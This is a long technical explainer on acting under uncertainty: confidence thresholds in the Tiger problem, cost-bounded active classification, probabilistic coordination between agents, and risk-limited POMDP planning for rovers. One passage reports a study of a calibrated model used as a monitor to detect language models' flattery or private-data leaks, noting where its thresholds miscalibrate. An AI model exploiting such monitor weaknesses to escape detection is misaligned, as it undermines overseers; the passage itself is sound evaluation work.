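If a sensor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, halving that advantage roughly quadruples the number of times the agent must listen to reach the same confidence. This is because the agent needs about twice as large a lead in observations favoring one answer over the other, and that lead grows half as fast.

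With a poor sensor, the rule can bind even with the original rewards. At 60% accuracy, the best policy without the rule is to open at a lead of four, when the agent is 83.5% sure, which gives a return of −21.5. The rule lowers the return to −24.0. Both returns are negative, so an agent that could decline the task for a return of zero should do so before listening.

At 50% accuracy, the growls carry no information, so the belief stays at 50%. The agent can never open a door under the rule and listens forever. This deadlock satisfies the rule because the agent never makes an error, but the agent also never finds the treasure, and its listening penalties grow without limit. Listening works as a fallback action only while it can still change the belief. Otherwise the agent needs a fallback that ends the task, such as declining or handing the decision to someone else.

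An agent can also reach a deadlock with a sensor that looks informative. Suppose that 12% of rooms have an echo that makes most growls seem to come from the wrong side, so that the sensor is right 15% of the time instead of 85%. The agent knows this figure but can't tell which kind of room it is in. After a hundred growls, mostly from the left, it will be almost certain that the room has either a tiger on the left and no echo or a tiger on the right and an echo. It can't tell these two cases apart by listening, so its confidence can never exceed 88%, which is below the 90% threshold. More listening removes random error but not an error that all the readings share. An agent that wrongly treated the growls as independent would pass the threshold after two or three.

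### A deadline and a spending cap

Most real tasks limit how long the agent can listen, so a minimum-confidence rule can leave it without an answer at the deadline. At 85% accuracy, the agent reaches 90% confidence within two listens 74.5% of the time and within four listens 93.5% of the time. At 60% accuracy, it reaches 90% confidence within ten listens only about 20% of the time.

*Cost-Bounded Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2018) addresses active classification, in which an agent chooses tests to find out which of several known models describes what it is examining. The designer sets a minimum confidence for each possible verdict, a maximum number of steps and a cap on total spending. The planner looks for the policy most likely to reach a verdict within those limits. It uses no reward for the verdict itself and no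 penalty for a wrong one, because the minimum confidence already limits the error.

Their main example is a patient who has one of two diseases, each equally likely at first. The doctor can see whether the illness is at an early, medium or late stage, but not which disease it is. At each step, the doctor gives treatment 1, gives treatment 2 or only watches. Each treatment works better against its own disease, so the patient's response is evidence of which disease it is. The doctor needs at least 80% confidence to name disease 1 and 70% to name disease 2, and must keep the total cost to 10 or less.

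Suppose the doctor starts with treatment 2, which costs 5 at the early stage. The patient gets worse with probability 0.4 under disease 1 and 0.1 under disease 2, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. If the patient gets worse, the belief in disease 1 becomes 0.2 / 0.25 = 80%, which is just enough for a verdict. If the patient stays at the early stage, the belief in disease 2 is only 60%. Neither of the other actions can produce a verdict in one step, so the best chance of reaching one in a single step is 25%.

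Wu and colleagues show in simulations that a verdict becomes more likely with more steps and less likely with higher thresholds. A reader can work out the first two steps by hand from their transition probabilities.

| Confidence required for disease 1 / disease 2 | Best chance of a verdict in one step | Best chance in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 70% | 25% | 71.5% |
| 90% / 80% | 0% | 33% |
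| 95% / 90% | 0% | 0% |

The spending cap causes the zero for two steps in the bottom row. Giving treatment 2 and then treatment 1 could bring the belief in disease 1 to 96.6%, but it costs 5 + 6 = 11, and the cap is 10. Raising the cap to 11 would lift the chance of a verdict from zero to 14.5%.

To achieve the 71.5% in the top row, the doctor must begin by withholding treatment. The patient then gets worse 60% of the time, and giving treatment 1 at the medium stage produces a verdict whatever happens next. The policy lets the illness progress because treating a sicker patient reveals more, and the objective doesn't penalize this.

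The researchers also describe a version in which the agent must reach its verdict before the illness gets to the late stage. The best policy has a 55% chance of doing so within two steps. It still begins by withholding treatment, and 16.5% of patients reach the late stage. Giving treatment 2, then treatment 1 if the patient is still at the early stage, would lower the chance of a verdict to 49%, but no patient would reach the late stage within the two steps. The planner chooses the first policy because it counts a late-stage illness and a missing verdict as equally bad failures. A designer who considers late-stage illness worse would have to set a separate limit on the chance of reaching it.

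In another example, a surveillance system has to decide whether a moving target is a human intruder or an animal. Watching costs 1 and sounding an alarm costs 3, with a cost cap of 8 and a required confidence of 70%. In the two runs that Wu and colleagues illustrate, the system mostly watches and sounds the alarm near the end. A human tends to run for a hiding place, while an animal runs in any direction, so the response to the alarm identifies the target, at a total cost of 7.

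In *Constrained Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ahmadi and colleagues (2020) maximise the chance of reaching a verdict instead of requiring one. Earlier work on robot planning required the agent to reach its goal with certainty, but they argue that in many problems no policy can guarantee this. In the Tiger problem, for example, the growls may alternate between left and right until the deadline, however late it is.

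The 2020 paper also puts an upper limit on confidence, to protect privacy. A video platform infers whether a user is interested in the current programme from how soon they skip the advertisements it chooses. It may decide once it is 80% confident, but it must never be more than 75% confident of the user's gender. Each advertisement counts as 1, 2 or 3 units depending on its length, and the total may not exceed 9.

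The minimum confidence and the spending cap are hard constraints here, since the platform can always withhold a verdict or stop showing advertisements. The privacy limit is weaker because the platform can't control how a user reacts, and one revealing reaction can push its belief about gender past 75%. Wu and colleagues count such a run as a failure, but no worse than running out of time. So when a platform has one advertisement left and no verdict, it risks no extra penalty by choosing the one most likely to produce a verdict, even if that one may reveal the user's gender.

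## Two agents who must act together: being sure and being right

The 90% rule for the two doors limits what the agent may do at each belief. A designer who cares more about results may instead require the agent to be right at least 90% of the time when it opens a door. Zamir and Moses (2020) show in *Probably Approximately Knowing* that an agent can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

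One example is a criminal trial, where a judge may convict only if she believes very strongly that the defendant is guilty. This requirement concerns her belief and applies to every verdict. A court could get 95% of its convictions right and still break the rule by convicting a few people whom the judge thought innocent.

Moses (2016) argues in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that if a condition must always hold when an agent acts, the agent must know that it holds. For example, if two programs must never write to the same file at once, neither may write until it knows that the other isn't writing. Zamir and Moses extend this result by asking what an agent has to believe when the condition only needs to hold with high probability.

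### Alice fires whatever Bob replies

Alice and Bob want to fire at the same moment but can communicate only by messages, each with a 10% chance of getting lost. Half the time, Alice starts with a "go" signal. Neither may fire without it, and the probability that both fire, given that Alice fires, must be at least 95%. Zamir and Moses based the example on one in Halpern and Tuttle's *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (1993).

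When Alice has the signal, she sends Bob two messages in the first round. If at least one arrives, Bob replies "Yes" in the second round and fires in the third. If neither arrives, he replies "No" and doesn't fire. Alice fires in the third round whatever she hears back.

The probability that both of Alice's messages get lost is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Bob joins her 99% of the time, which meets the 95% requirement. Alice's belief when she fires depends on the reply.

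| What Alice receives | How often | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1% | 100% |
| Nothing | 10% | 99% |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% | 0% |

If nothing arrives, Alice learns only that Bob's reply got lost. A "Yes" is as likely to get lost as a "No", so her belief stays at 99%. If "No" arrives, she is certain that Bob won't fire, and she fires anyway. This happens in 0.9% of the runs in which she fires.

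Zamir and Moses don't recommend this plan, and they point out that Alice could improve it by holding fire after a "No". She would then fire alone only if both her messages and Bob's "No" were lost, which has a probability of 0.001. She would fire in 99.1% of runs with the signal, so her success rate would be 0.990 / 0.991, or 99.9%. The pair would lose no successful runs, because Bob doesn't fire in the runs where she now holds back.

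If a stricter rule required Alice to be at least 99.5% sure, she would fire only after receiving a "Yes" and would never fire alone. But Bob can't tell whether his "Yes" arrived, so he would fire alone whenever it got lost.

| When Alice fires | How often Alice is right when she fires | How often Bob is right when he fires | How often both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Unless she receives "No" | 99.9% | 100% | 99% |
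| Only after "Yes" | 100% | 90% | 89.1% |

The 95% requirement applies only to Alice's firing, so the third plan meets it perfectly even though Bob fires alone in 9.9% of runs with the signal. When two agents must act together, the designer needs to set a limit for each.

These figures also assume that messages get lost at random and at a known rate. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a version in which an adversary chooses which messages to drop. In one method, an agent secretly picks a random number from 1 to R, where R is the number of rounds, and includes it in its messages. The agents then disagree only if the adversary's choices match that number, which happens with probability 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can do better. Reducing the chance of disagreement to 5% therefore takes 20 rounds, and reducing it to 1%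 takes 100. Alice and Bob need only two rounds of messages when losses are random.

### When a belief threshold is enough

In most cases, an agent that has correct beliefs and acts only when it is at least 90% sure will be right at least 90% of the time. Zamir and Moses found an exception for agents that choose at random.

In one counterexample, an agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to perform an action, and the required condition is that the agent does not perform it. Before seeing the coin, the agent gives the condition a probability of 50%, which meets a threshold of 50%. But the condition is false every time the agent performs the action, so the agent's success rate is zero.

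The example is artificial, but Zamir and Moses note that the same thing can happen when the action is sending a message and the condition depends on how the recipient reacts. Suppose a robot sounds its horn in a random 10% of rounds, and should do so only if a nearby dog will stay calm. The dog bolts whenever it hears the horn and is otherwise calm. Just before the robot makes its random choice, it is 90% sure that the dog will stay calm, because it is 90% sure that it won't sound the horn. The robot therefore meets a 90% threshold every time it sounds the horn, even though the dog always bolts.

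To rule out such cases, Zamir and Moses require what they call local-state independence. Let ℓ be everything the agent knows at some moment, φ the condition that should hold and α the action. For every ℓ, the following must be true:

P(φ and α | ℓ) = P(φ | ℓ) × P(α | ℓ).

The requirement is that, given what the agent knows, learning that it is about to act does not change the probability of the condition. This fails in the horn example, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

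The requirement holds if the agent's information fully determines whether it acts, leaving nothing to random choice. It also holds if past events have already settled whether the condition is true. In the Tiger problem, the tiger is behind one of the doors before the agent chooses, so even an agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to listen or open a door would meet the requirement. A designer who can't be sure of either could have the agent calculate how likely the condition is *if it acts*. The robot would then assign zero probability to the dog staying calm.

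With local-state independence, a threshold on belief guarantees the success rate. To see why, we can group the occasions on which the agent acts by what it knew at the time. Within each group, the agent's belief equals the share of occasions on which the condition holds. If that share is at least 90% in every group, it is at least 90% overall.

### Right on average

The same sorting leads to the main theorem. Under local-state independence, the agent's success rate when it acts equals its average belief when it acts. For Alice's original plan, the average is

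0.891 × 1 + 0.100 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99,

which is the pair's success rate. A limit on the success rate is therefore a limit on average risk, not on the risk of each act. It also follows that an agent can raise its success rate by giving up the acts it is least sure of, as Alice does when she holds fire after a "No".

An agent can even meet a required success rate while its confidence almost never reaches that rate. Zamir and Moses prove this for any threshold below 100%. For a threshold of 90%, suppose that a door is safe 90% of the time and that an inspector knows whether it is. If the door is unsafe, the inspector says "no comment". If it is safe, the inspector usually says the same but sometimes says "all clear", which the agent hears in 1% of all cases. The agent opens the door whatever it hears, so it is right 90% of the time, but in the 99% of cases where it hears "no comment",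 it is only about 89.9% sure that the door is safe.

After "no comment", the agent's belief that the door is safe is 0.89 / 0.99, or 89.9%. Its belief is therefore below 90% in 99% of the times it acts, but it is right 90% of the time. Its belief must reach 90% at least occasionally, because an average can't be 90% if every value is lower.

This case is harmless in practice, since 89.9% is very close to 90%. Alice's case is more troubling because she fires with no hope of success. A supervisor who sees only a good success rate would want to know how often an agent could be that unsure.

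### What a success rate reveals about belief

Zamir and Moses prove that if the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δε, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its belief when it acts is at least 1 − ε. The proof uses the gap between each belief and certainty, which averages at most δε. If the gap were larger than ε in more than a share δ of the acts, those acts alone would push the average above δε.

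Setting δ equal to ε gives a simpler version. If the success rate is at least 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent is at least 1 − ε sure when it acts. Zamir and Moses say that such an agent "probably approximately knows" that the condition holds.

| Success rate | ε | What must be true of the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.01 | At least 99% sure in at least 99% of its acts |
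| 99% | 0.10 | At least 90% sure in at least 90% of its acts |
| 95% | 0.22 | At least 78% sure in at least 78% of its acts |
| 90% | 0.32 | At least 68% sure in at least 68% of its acts |

The result is useful for success rates very close to 100% but weak at 90%. An agent that is 68.4% sure in 31.6% of its acts and certain in all the others has a success rate of 90%, so the bottom row can't be improved. Choosing δ and ε separately doesn't help much. With a success rate of 90%, the agent must be at least 80% sure in half of its acts, but the bound sets no minimum share in which it must be 90% sure. A good success rate is therefore poor evidence that the agent met a designer's requirement to be 90% sure each time.

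Given Alice's 99% success rate, the bound guarantees only that she is at least 90% sure in 90% of her acts, but she is actually at least 99% sure in 99.1% of them.

### When the beliefs are wrong

All of these theorems assume that the agent's belief is correct given its information. The agent must know how likely each hidden state was at the start and how reliable its observations are.

Bob's confidence that Alice will fire can depend heavily on how likely she was to have the signal. Suppose he receives no message from her. Either she had no signal and sent nothing, or she had it and both messages got lost. If she has the signal half the time, these possibilities have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so Bob should be about 1% sure that she will fire under the original plan. If she has the signal 99% of the time, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0099, and he should be about 50%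 sure. Zamir and Moses point out that Bob's belief is undefined if nobody can give a probability for the signal.

An agent that starts from the wrong probabilities can have a good overall record and still be badly wrong in one kind of case. Suppose that the tiger is really on the left 95% of the time, but the agent assumes 50%. It opens a door at a lead of two, when it believes that it is 97% sure. Whichever side the tiger is on, the chance that the agent picks the wrong side is 3.02%. Its overall error rate is therefore

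0.95 × 0.0302 + 0.05 × 0.0302 = 3.02%,

exactly as the agent expects. The errors are very unevenly spread, however. In 1,000 rounds, the tiger is on the left about 950 times and on the right about 50 times.

| Agent's verdict | Tiger really on the left | Tiger really on the right | Share of verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tiger on the left" | 921.3 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| "Tiger on the right" | 28.7 | 48.5 | 37% |

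The 37% is 28.7 / (28.7 + 48.5). The agent rarely mishears often enough to get the side wrong, but the tiger is on the left so much more often than on the right that these mistakes make up a large share of the agent's few "right" verdicts.

A supervisor who compared the agent's average confidence with its success rate would find that both are 97% and might conclude that the agent is well calibrated. The supervisor would see the problem only by checking the two verdicts separately.

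With the correct starting belief, the odds that the tiger is on the right after a lead of two from that side are 32 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 1.7 to 1, so the agent should be only 63% sure and should keep listening. A lead of three would bring it to 90.5%, which just meets the 90% rule. The agent stops too early because it is overconfident. *Audited calibration under regime shift as a computational test of support-structured broadcast* (2026) describes the same danger for systems that take another sample only when their confidence is below a threshold.

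Correcting the agent's starting belief might not make it err less often. An agent that knew the tiger was on the left in 95% of rounds would satisfy the 90% rule before listening. It could open the right-hand door at once and would meet the tiger in 5% of rounds, more often than the misinformed agent. But its belief would be correct, and the designer could see that preventing more errors would require a stricter rule.

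Halpern and Pucella (2005) point out in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* that if a test is occasionally wrong, even a highly reliable one, a "Yes" from it need not make the fact in question probable. The "Yes" is evidence for the fact, but the probability also depends on how likely the fact was beforehand.

The same problem affects current AI systems. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well Jev, a model its developer trained to give calibrated probabilities, could detect bad behaviour by language models, such as flattery or leaking private data. Jev was good at ranking cases by how suspicious they were. But its average probability often differed from the actual rate of bad behaviour on a benchmark, so a cut-off such as 50% meant different things on different benchmarks. The median calibration error was 0.168, compared with the 0.074 that chance alone would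 explain. Guo and colleagues recommend using ten labelled examples to choose the cut-off for each benchmark. Labelled data can also support a formal guarantee, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that thresholds certified in this way rarely missed their error targets.

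## A rover with a limit on risk for the whole mission

A planetary rover makes thousands of decisions, and a single bad one can end its mission. Its operators care about the chance that it fails at any point. Neither a confidence threshold for each act nor an average success rate limits that chance. A 2023 poster on planning for rovers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) includes such a limit in its sample goal of maximising the volume of data with less than a 0.0001 chance that the battery voltage drops too low.

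### How risk adds up

If a rover makes n drives, each with an independent risk p of disaster, it survives them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the 65% for ten door openings at a 10% risk each.

The sum of the individual risks is a simpler upper limit on the mission's total risk, known as the union bound or Boole's inequality. The sum is never too low, because it counts every run with a disaster at least once and a run with two disasters twice.

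| Risk per drive | Drives | Union bound | Exact total if the risks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 5% | 35 | 175% | 83% |

The union bound is close to exact when the total is small and useless once the sum reaches 100%. Unlike the formula for independent risks, it also holds when the risks are linked. Suppose a wheel has a 10% chance of being cracked, and a cracked wheel will break on any drive. Considered separately, each of ten drives has a 10% risk. The formula for independent risks gives a total of 65%, and the union bound gives 100%. The true total is 10%, because a rover that completes its first drive must have a sound wheel.

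A designer can work backward from the bound to set a limit for each drive. Keeping the risk of each of 100 drives at or below 0.05% keeps the total risk at or below 5%. JPL's limit of 0.0001, spread evenly over 1,000 decisions, would allow a risk of one in ten million for each.

### Sharing out a risk budget

An equal split keeps the mission within its risk limit but often rules out plans that would also meet it. Suppose a rover may take a total risk of 5% over ten drives. Nine cross flat ground at a risk of 0.1% each, and one crosses a ridge at a risk of 3%. An equal split allows 0.5% per drive, which forbids the ridge, even though the ten risks add up to only 3.9%. A planner that can divide the 5% unequally can assign most of it to the ridge drive.

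Dividing the risk budget is harder when the planner keeps changing its plan. Working out a whole mission in advance usually takes too long, so many planners look a few steps ahead, take the first step and then plan again. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, show how such a planner can exceed its risk limit. Suppose a mission has 100 steps and a total limit of 5%, and the planner looks ten steps ahead. If each ten-step plan is allowed a tenth of the budget, or 0.5%, a plan may put the whole 0.5% on its first step and none on the other nine. The planner takes that step, plans again and receives another 0.5%. Over 100 steps, the risks can add up to 50%, ten times the limit.

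The solution is to subtract each step's risk from the budget after the vehicle takes that step. The risk stays subtracted even if the step causes no collision. If the vehicle has to run indefinitely, a designer can also add a small allowance to the budget at every step. The chance of any collision is then at most the starting budget plus all the allowances so far.

Before each move, the planner also checks that the vehicle could make an emergency stop right afterwards without exceeding the budget. It counts the risks of both the move and the stop against the budget. If no plan fits within what remains, the vehicle stops. This fallback works in theory because Huang and colleagues define a stationary vehicle as safe, so their guarantee doesn't cover another vehicle hitting a stopped truck. The assumption is more reasonable for a rover, which can usually wait for instructions.

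The guarantee also relies on correct predictions of how other vehicles will move. In two driving simulations, the method was both safer and less cautious than the alternatives. Huang and colleagues also ran it on a real heavy truck.

### Writing the limit into the problem

A chance constraint limits the probability that a failure occurs at any point during a whole run. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, worked out how to plan under such a limit when the true state is hidden, a problem they call a chance-constrained POMDP. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, write the problem as follows:

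maximise the expected total reward from b₀, subject to P(failure at any step | b₀, π) ≤ Δ.

Here b₀ is the starting belief, π is the policy and Δ is the limit. The designer lists which combinations of state and action count as failures. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones, but a crash counts the same on any day.

The probability on the left is the execution risk: the chance, from the present belief onward, that following the policy leads to a failure. To calculate it, the planner splits it into the risk now and the risk later. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) derives the formula for an agent that can see its true state. With a hidden state, the agent averages over what it might observe:

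er(b) = r(b) + [1 − r(b)] × Σₒ P(o) × er(bₒ).

- r(b) is the probability of failing at the present step.
- 1 − r(b) is the probability of getting through it, since only a surviving rover can fail later.
- P(o) is the probability of observation o, given that the rover has survived.
- er(bₒ) is the execution risk from the belief that the rover will hold after observing o.

At the last step nothing lies ahead, so er(b) is just r(b). The planner starts there and works backwards.

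Suppose that the first leg of a route has a 2% risk. The rover then looks at the slope ahead, which appears firm 80% of the time and loose 20% of the time. Driving on carries a further risk of 3% if the slope looks firm and 20% if it looks loose. The execution risk of always driving on is

0.02 + 0.98 × (0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 8.3%.

If the rover instead takes a detour with a 1% risk whenever the slope looks loose, the total falls to 4.5%. A mission limit of 5% rules out the first policy and allows the second.

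The condition "given that the rover has survived" matters when the same hidden fault could cause several failures. With the suspect wheel, the first drive has a 10% risk. If the rover survives it, the wheel is sound and the second drive adds no risk, so the risk of two drives is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0 = 10%. A planner that did not update its belief after the first drive would calculate 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%.

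### Cutting off branches that are too risky

The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the length of the mission, so the planner can't check them all. Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO*, starts from the first belief and builds a branching diagram of the actions the rover could take and the observations that could follow. For beliefs it hasn't explored yet, it uses optimistic estimates, with a reward at least as high as the best possible and a risk no higher than the lowest possible. It then explores further along the most promising policy, replaces estimates with calculated values and passes these back to the start. It repeats these steps until the most promising policy contains no unexplored beliefs.

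The optimistic guess about risk lets RAO* discard a branch early. If a branch would break the limit even on the most favourable assumptions about everything else, it will certainly break it in reality. In the slope example, rearranging the recursion shows how much risk the rover may take after seeing loose ground under a 5% mission limit:

[(0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 − 0.8 × (risk after "firm")] / 0.2.

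If the planner hasn't examined the "firm" branch and assumes that its risk is zero, the ceiling is 15.3%. Driving on over loose ground has a 20% risk, which is above that ceiling, so RAO* can already drop it. Once the planner has calculated the 3% risk after "firm", the ceiling falls to 3.3%.

A branch that passes this test may still be too risky. A route over the loose ground with a 10% risk would pass at the first ceiling and fail at the second. The planner therefore has to check the surviving actions again, and Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) criticise RAO* for this in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*.

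The weakness is more serious if the planner has to act before it finishes. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk limit of two-thirds. If RAO* stops early, it assumes that an unexplored state is harmless, so it accepts a plan with an estimated risk of one-quarter when the true risk is three-quarters. A planner that may have to act at any moment also needs a pessimistic estimate of risk.

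Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on two kinds of problem, restoring a power supply and planning for autonomous science agents. According to *Vulcan* (2018), which describes a rival method based on random simulation, RAO* solves very large problems quickly when its guesses are good. In the worst case, it may have to go through every possible policy.

### The rover that drives on after bad news

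A limit that applies only at the start of a mission has a stranger flaw. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* with a rover in a cave with two tunnels, A and B. Rocks in a tunnel do 10 units of damage to the wheels, and the expected damage for the whole trip must not exceed 5. A POMDP with this kind of limit on an expected total is called a constrained POMDP.

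Tunnel A is equally likely to be rocky or clear, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the rover should be 80% sure the tunnel is rocky, so the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8. If the sensor reports a clear tunnel, the expected damage falls to 2. Each report comes up half the time, so the expected damage averages 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which just meets the limit.

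In a simplified version with rewards, Ho and colleagues compare two policies. Heading for tunnel A and driving through regardless of what the sensor reports earns 12 on average. Choosing B at the start earns 10. Both have an expected damage of 5, so the planner picks the one that earns 12.

In half of all runs, the sensor then reports rocks. The rover drives on with an expected damage of 8, although it could still switch to B and stay within the limit. The planner's calculations are correct, because the limit applies to the average over both reports, and the expected damage of 2 after a good report offsets the 8 after a bad one. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

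If the rover plans again after the report, it avoids driving into the rocks. But it headed for A because its original plan was to go through whether the report was good or bad. If it turns back at every bad report, it earns less than it would have by choosing B at once. In simulations, a planner that replanned at each step earned 6.1 on average, about half of the 12 that had made A look attractive.

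A limit on the probability of failure has the same flaw if it applies only at the start. In the slope example, if the risk after "firm" were 0.5% instead of 3%, the 5% mission limit would let the rover take a 13.3% risk after seeing loose ground. Zhitnikov and Indelman say that RAO* partly corrects this, because it also enforces the limit from each later belief.

### Imposing the limit again at every later belief

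Ho and colleagues' repair is to require that the limit hold at every belief the rover could reach, counting the expected damage it has already accepted. They call the result a recursively constrained POMDP. Let d be the remaining allowance and c the original limit. Then

d₀ = c, and dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ,

where C(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected damage of the action taken at step t. The expected damage from each belief onward must never exceed d. The discount factor γ makes later damage count for less, so dividing by it converts the remaining allowance into later units. For example, a rover with an allowance of 5 that accepts an expected damage of 1 has 4 left, and at γ = 0.95 this permits 4.2 units at the next step.

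In the cave, γ is 1 and the approach to tunnel A does no damage, so the allowance is still 5 when the sensor reports rocks. Driving on has an expected damage of 8, which exceeds the allowance and rules out the policy that earns 12. The best remaining policy is to choose B at the start, which has an expected damage of 5.

Like the vehicle's risk budget, the allowance falls by the expected damage, whether or not any damage occurred. But the planner now takes future limits into account from the start, so it won't choose A if that choice depends on a drive that a later limit would forbid. The best plan for the whole trip therefore remains the best plan at each later point, a property known as Bellman's principle of optimality.

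The repair also removes the need for random choices. The best policy for an ordinary constrained POMDP may have to choose at random between a rewarding policy that breaks the limit and a less rewarding one that keeps it, so that the average stays within the limit. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the repeated limits, at least one of the best such policies makes no random choices. A policy like this is easier for an inspector to check.

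They compared their planner with a leading planner for ordinary constrained POMDPs. The third column of the table shows how often that planner let its remaining allowance fall below zero, which the new planner never did.

| Task and limit on expected cost | Reward, limit at start only | Runs that overspent | Reward, limit at every belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave (5) | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
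| Tiger with limited listening (3) | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 |
| Collecting rocks, small map (1) | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| Collecting rocks, larger map (1) | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| Three tunnels (1) | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |

The older planner overspent without breaking its own rule. Its average cost was close to the limit in four of the tasks and about half the limit on the small rock map, and its rule did not require it to keep the allowance above zero later on. The column measures how often the two rules disagree in practice, which is very often. The stricter rule reduced the reward by 2% on the larger rock map and by more than a third on the smaller one.

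The Tiger limit in this table applies to listening, not to opening the wrong door. Each listen counts as 1, and the expected total may not exceed 3. An agent that has used up its allowance can no longer gather evidence, so this kind of limit can make errors more likely.

Ho and colleagues present their rule as a compromise between a limit on the average and a worst-case limit. A limit on the average lets fortunate sequences of observations offset unfortunate ones. A worst-case limit allows no violation in any run, which is too strict when the rover can never be sure what is in front of it. Under their rule, the rover never knowingly accepts too much risk, so a run can exceed the limit only if the true state was worse than the rover had reason to expect.

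A rule that allows an expected damage of 5 also allows a 50% chance of a damage of 10. To limit the probability of failure instead, a designer can count failure as a damage of 1, end the run when it happens and use no discount. The expected damage then equals the chance of failure. A 2025 poster from JPL proposes extending the method to conditions about the order of events. In its example, the rover must, with probability at least p, keep power until it has finished its science and then until it has left a shadowed area.

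Ho and colleagues warn that the planner may never finish on some problems, because it sometimes has to look infinitely far ahead to confirm that a policy is acceptable. They tested it on tasks where a limited search was enough.

### Checking every belief the planner foresees

Zhitnikov and Indelman limit beliefs instead of totals. They argue that a chance constraint hides how risk varies with what the rover observes. Suppose one policy has a 5% risk after either of two equally likely observations, while another has no risk after the first and a 10% risk after the second. A chance constraint at the start can't tell them apart. Their safety rule from 2023 can:

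P(every belief in the planned future has P(safe) ≥ δ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The designer chooses two numbers, δ and ε. A belief is acceptable if the rover is at least δ sure that it is in a safe state. At most a share ε of the possible futures may contain an unacceptable belief. With δ = 0.95 and ε = 0, at every foreseen moment the rover must be at least 95% sure that it is safe. This rules out any policy whose risk can reach 10% after one of the observations.

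Zhitnikov and Indelman (2025), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, apply limits of this kind while the rover plans on the move. Their planner simulates possible futures much as the program behind the door-opening shield does. For each simulated action, it checks the predicted belief, which accounts for the action's likely effects, and the updated belief, which also accounts for the next observation. Zhitnikov and Indelman know of no earlier work that limits the predicted belief.

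Suppose a rover moves along the edge of a cliff and may accept at most a 5% chance of being in the danger zone. After the move, the predicted belief puts that chance at 6%. The next observation will reduce it to 1% in four cases out of five and raise it to 26% in the fifth. A planner that has simulated only the more common observation calculates a 1% risk and accepts the move, whereas the check on the predicted belief rejects it immediately because 6% exceeds the limit.

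The check on updated beliefs catches the opposite case, in which the average risk is within the limit but the rover would sometimes be in serious danger. For example, a predicted chance of 4% could be the average of a 0.5% chance after 90% of observations and a 35.5% chance after the other 10%.

If the planner could list every possible observation, the second check would make the first unnecessary, because an average can't exceed 5% if none of the values in it does. But a planner that works with continuous positions and sensor readings has to rely on a sample of observations, and the predicted belief covers the ones that the sample missed.

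When an action fails a check, the planner removes it and corrects the averages that the action has already influenced. For example, suppose ten simulations have passed through a belief. Six took a dangerous shortcut and returned 20 each, and four took a safe road and returned 5 each, so the average is 14. After the planner forbids the shortcut, the correct average is 5. Without this correction, the rover might head for that belief because of a reward it isn't allowed to collect.

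In simulations, the planner chose much safer actions than the baseline method, even when it had time to simulate very few futures, and it consistently did better on the objective. Zhitnikov and Indelman also prove that a version of their method converges to the right answer and that the chance of a substantial error shrinks exponentially.

The safety guarantee covers only the futures that the planner has simulated so far. It holds whenever the planner has to stop, which isn't true of RAO*, but a danger that no simulation has revealed may still exist. Limiting the risk at each belief also doesn't limit the risk over the whole mission. If a rover is exactly 99% sure of being safe at each of 100 moments, the chance that it is in danger at least once could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the dangers at different moments are linked.

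### A threshold that moves during planning

*ConstrainedZero* returns to a limit on risk for the whole run but uses a neural network to estimate that risk. From a summary of the belief, the network estimates which actions look promising, how much reward to expect and how likely a failure is. It learns from many simulated runs, each labeled by whether it ended in failure. With these estimates, the planner doesn't have to simulate every future to its end.

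During planning, the program combines an action's immediate risk p with the network's estimate p′ of the later risk as p + (1 − p)p′, which has the same form as the execution-risk recursion. Moss and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that present and later failures are independent. When they aren't, as with the suspect wheel, the formula can be wrong unless p′ already takes the rover's survival into account. Moss and colleagues also allow a discount factor on the later part, and any factor below 1 understates the total risk.

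If the designer fixes the limit too low, such a planner may have no permitted action. *ConstrainedZero* deals with this by adjusting the threshold at each belief as it plans. If the estimated risk of the action it has just explored is above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ), where Δ is the target risk and η sets the size of the adjustment. Otherwise, the threshold falls by ηΔ. With a target of 1% and η = 0.1, it rises by 0.099 or falls by 0.001, so one estimate above the threshold offsets 99 below it.

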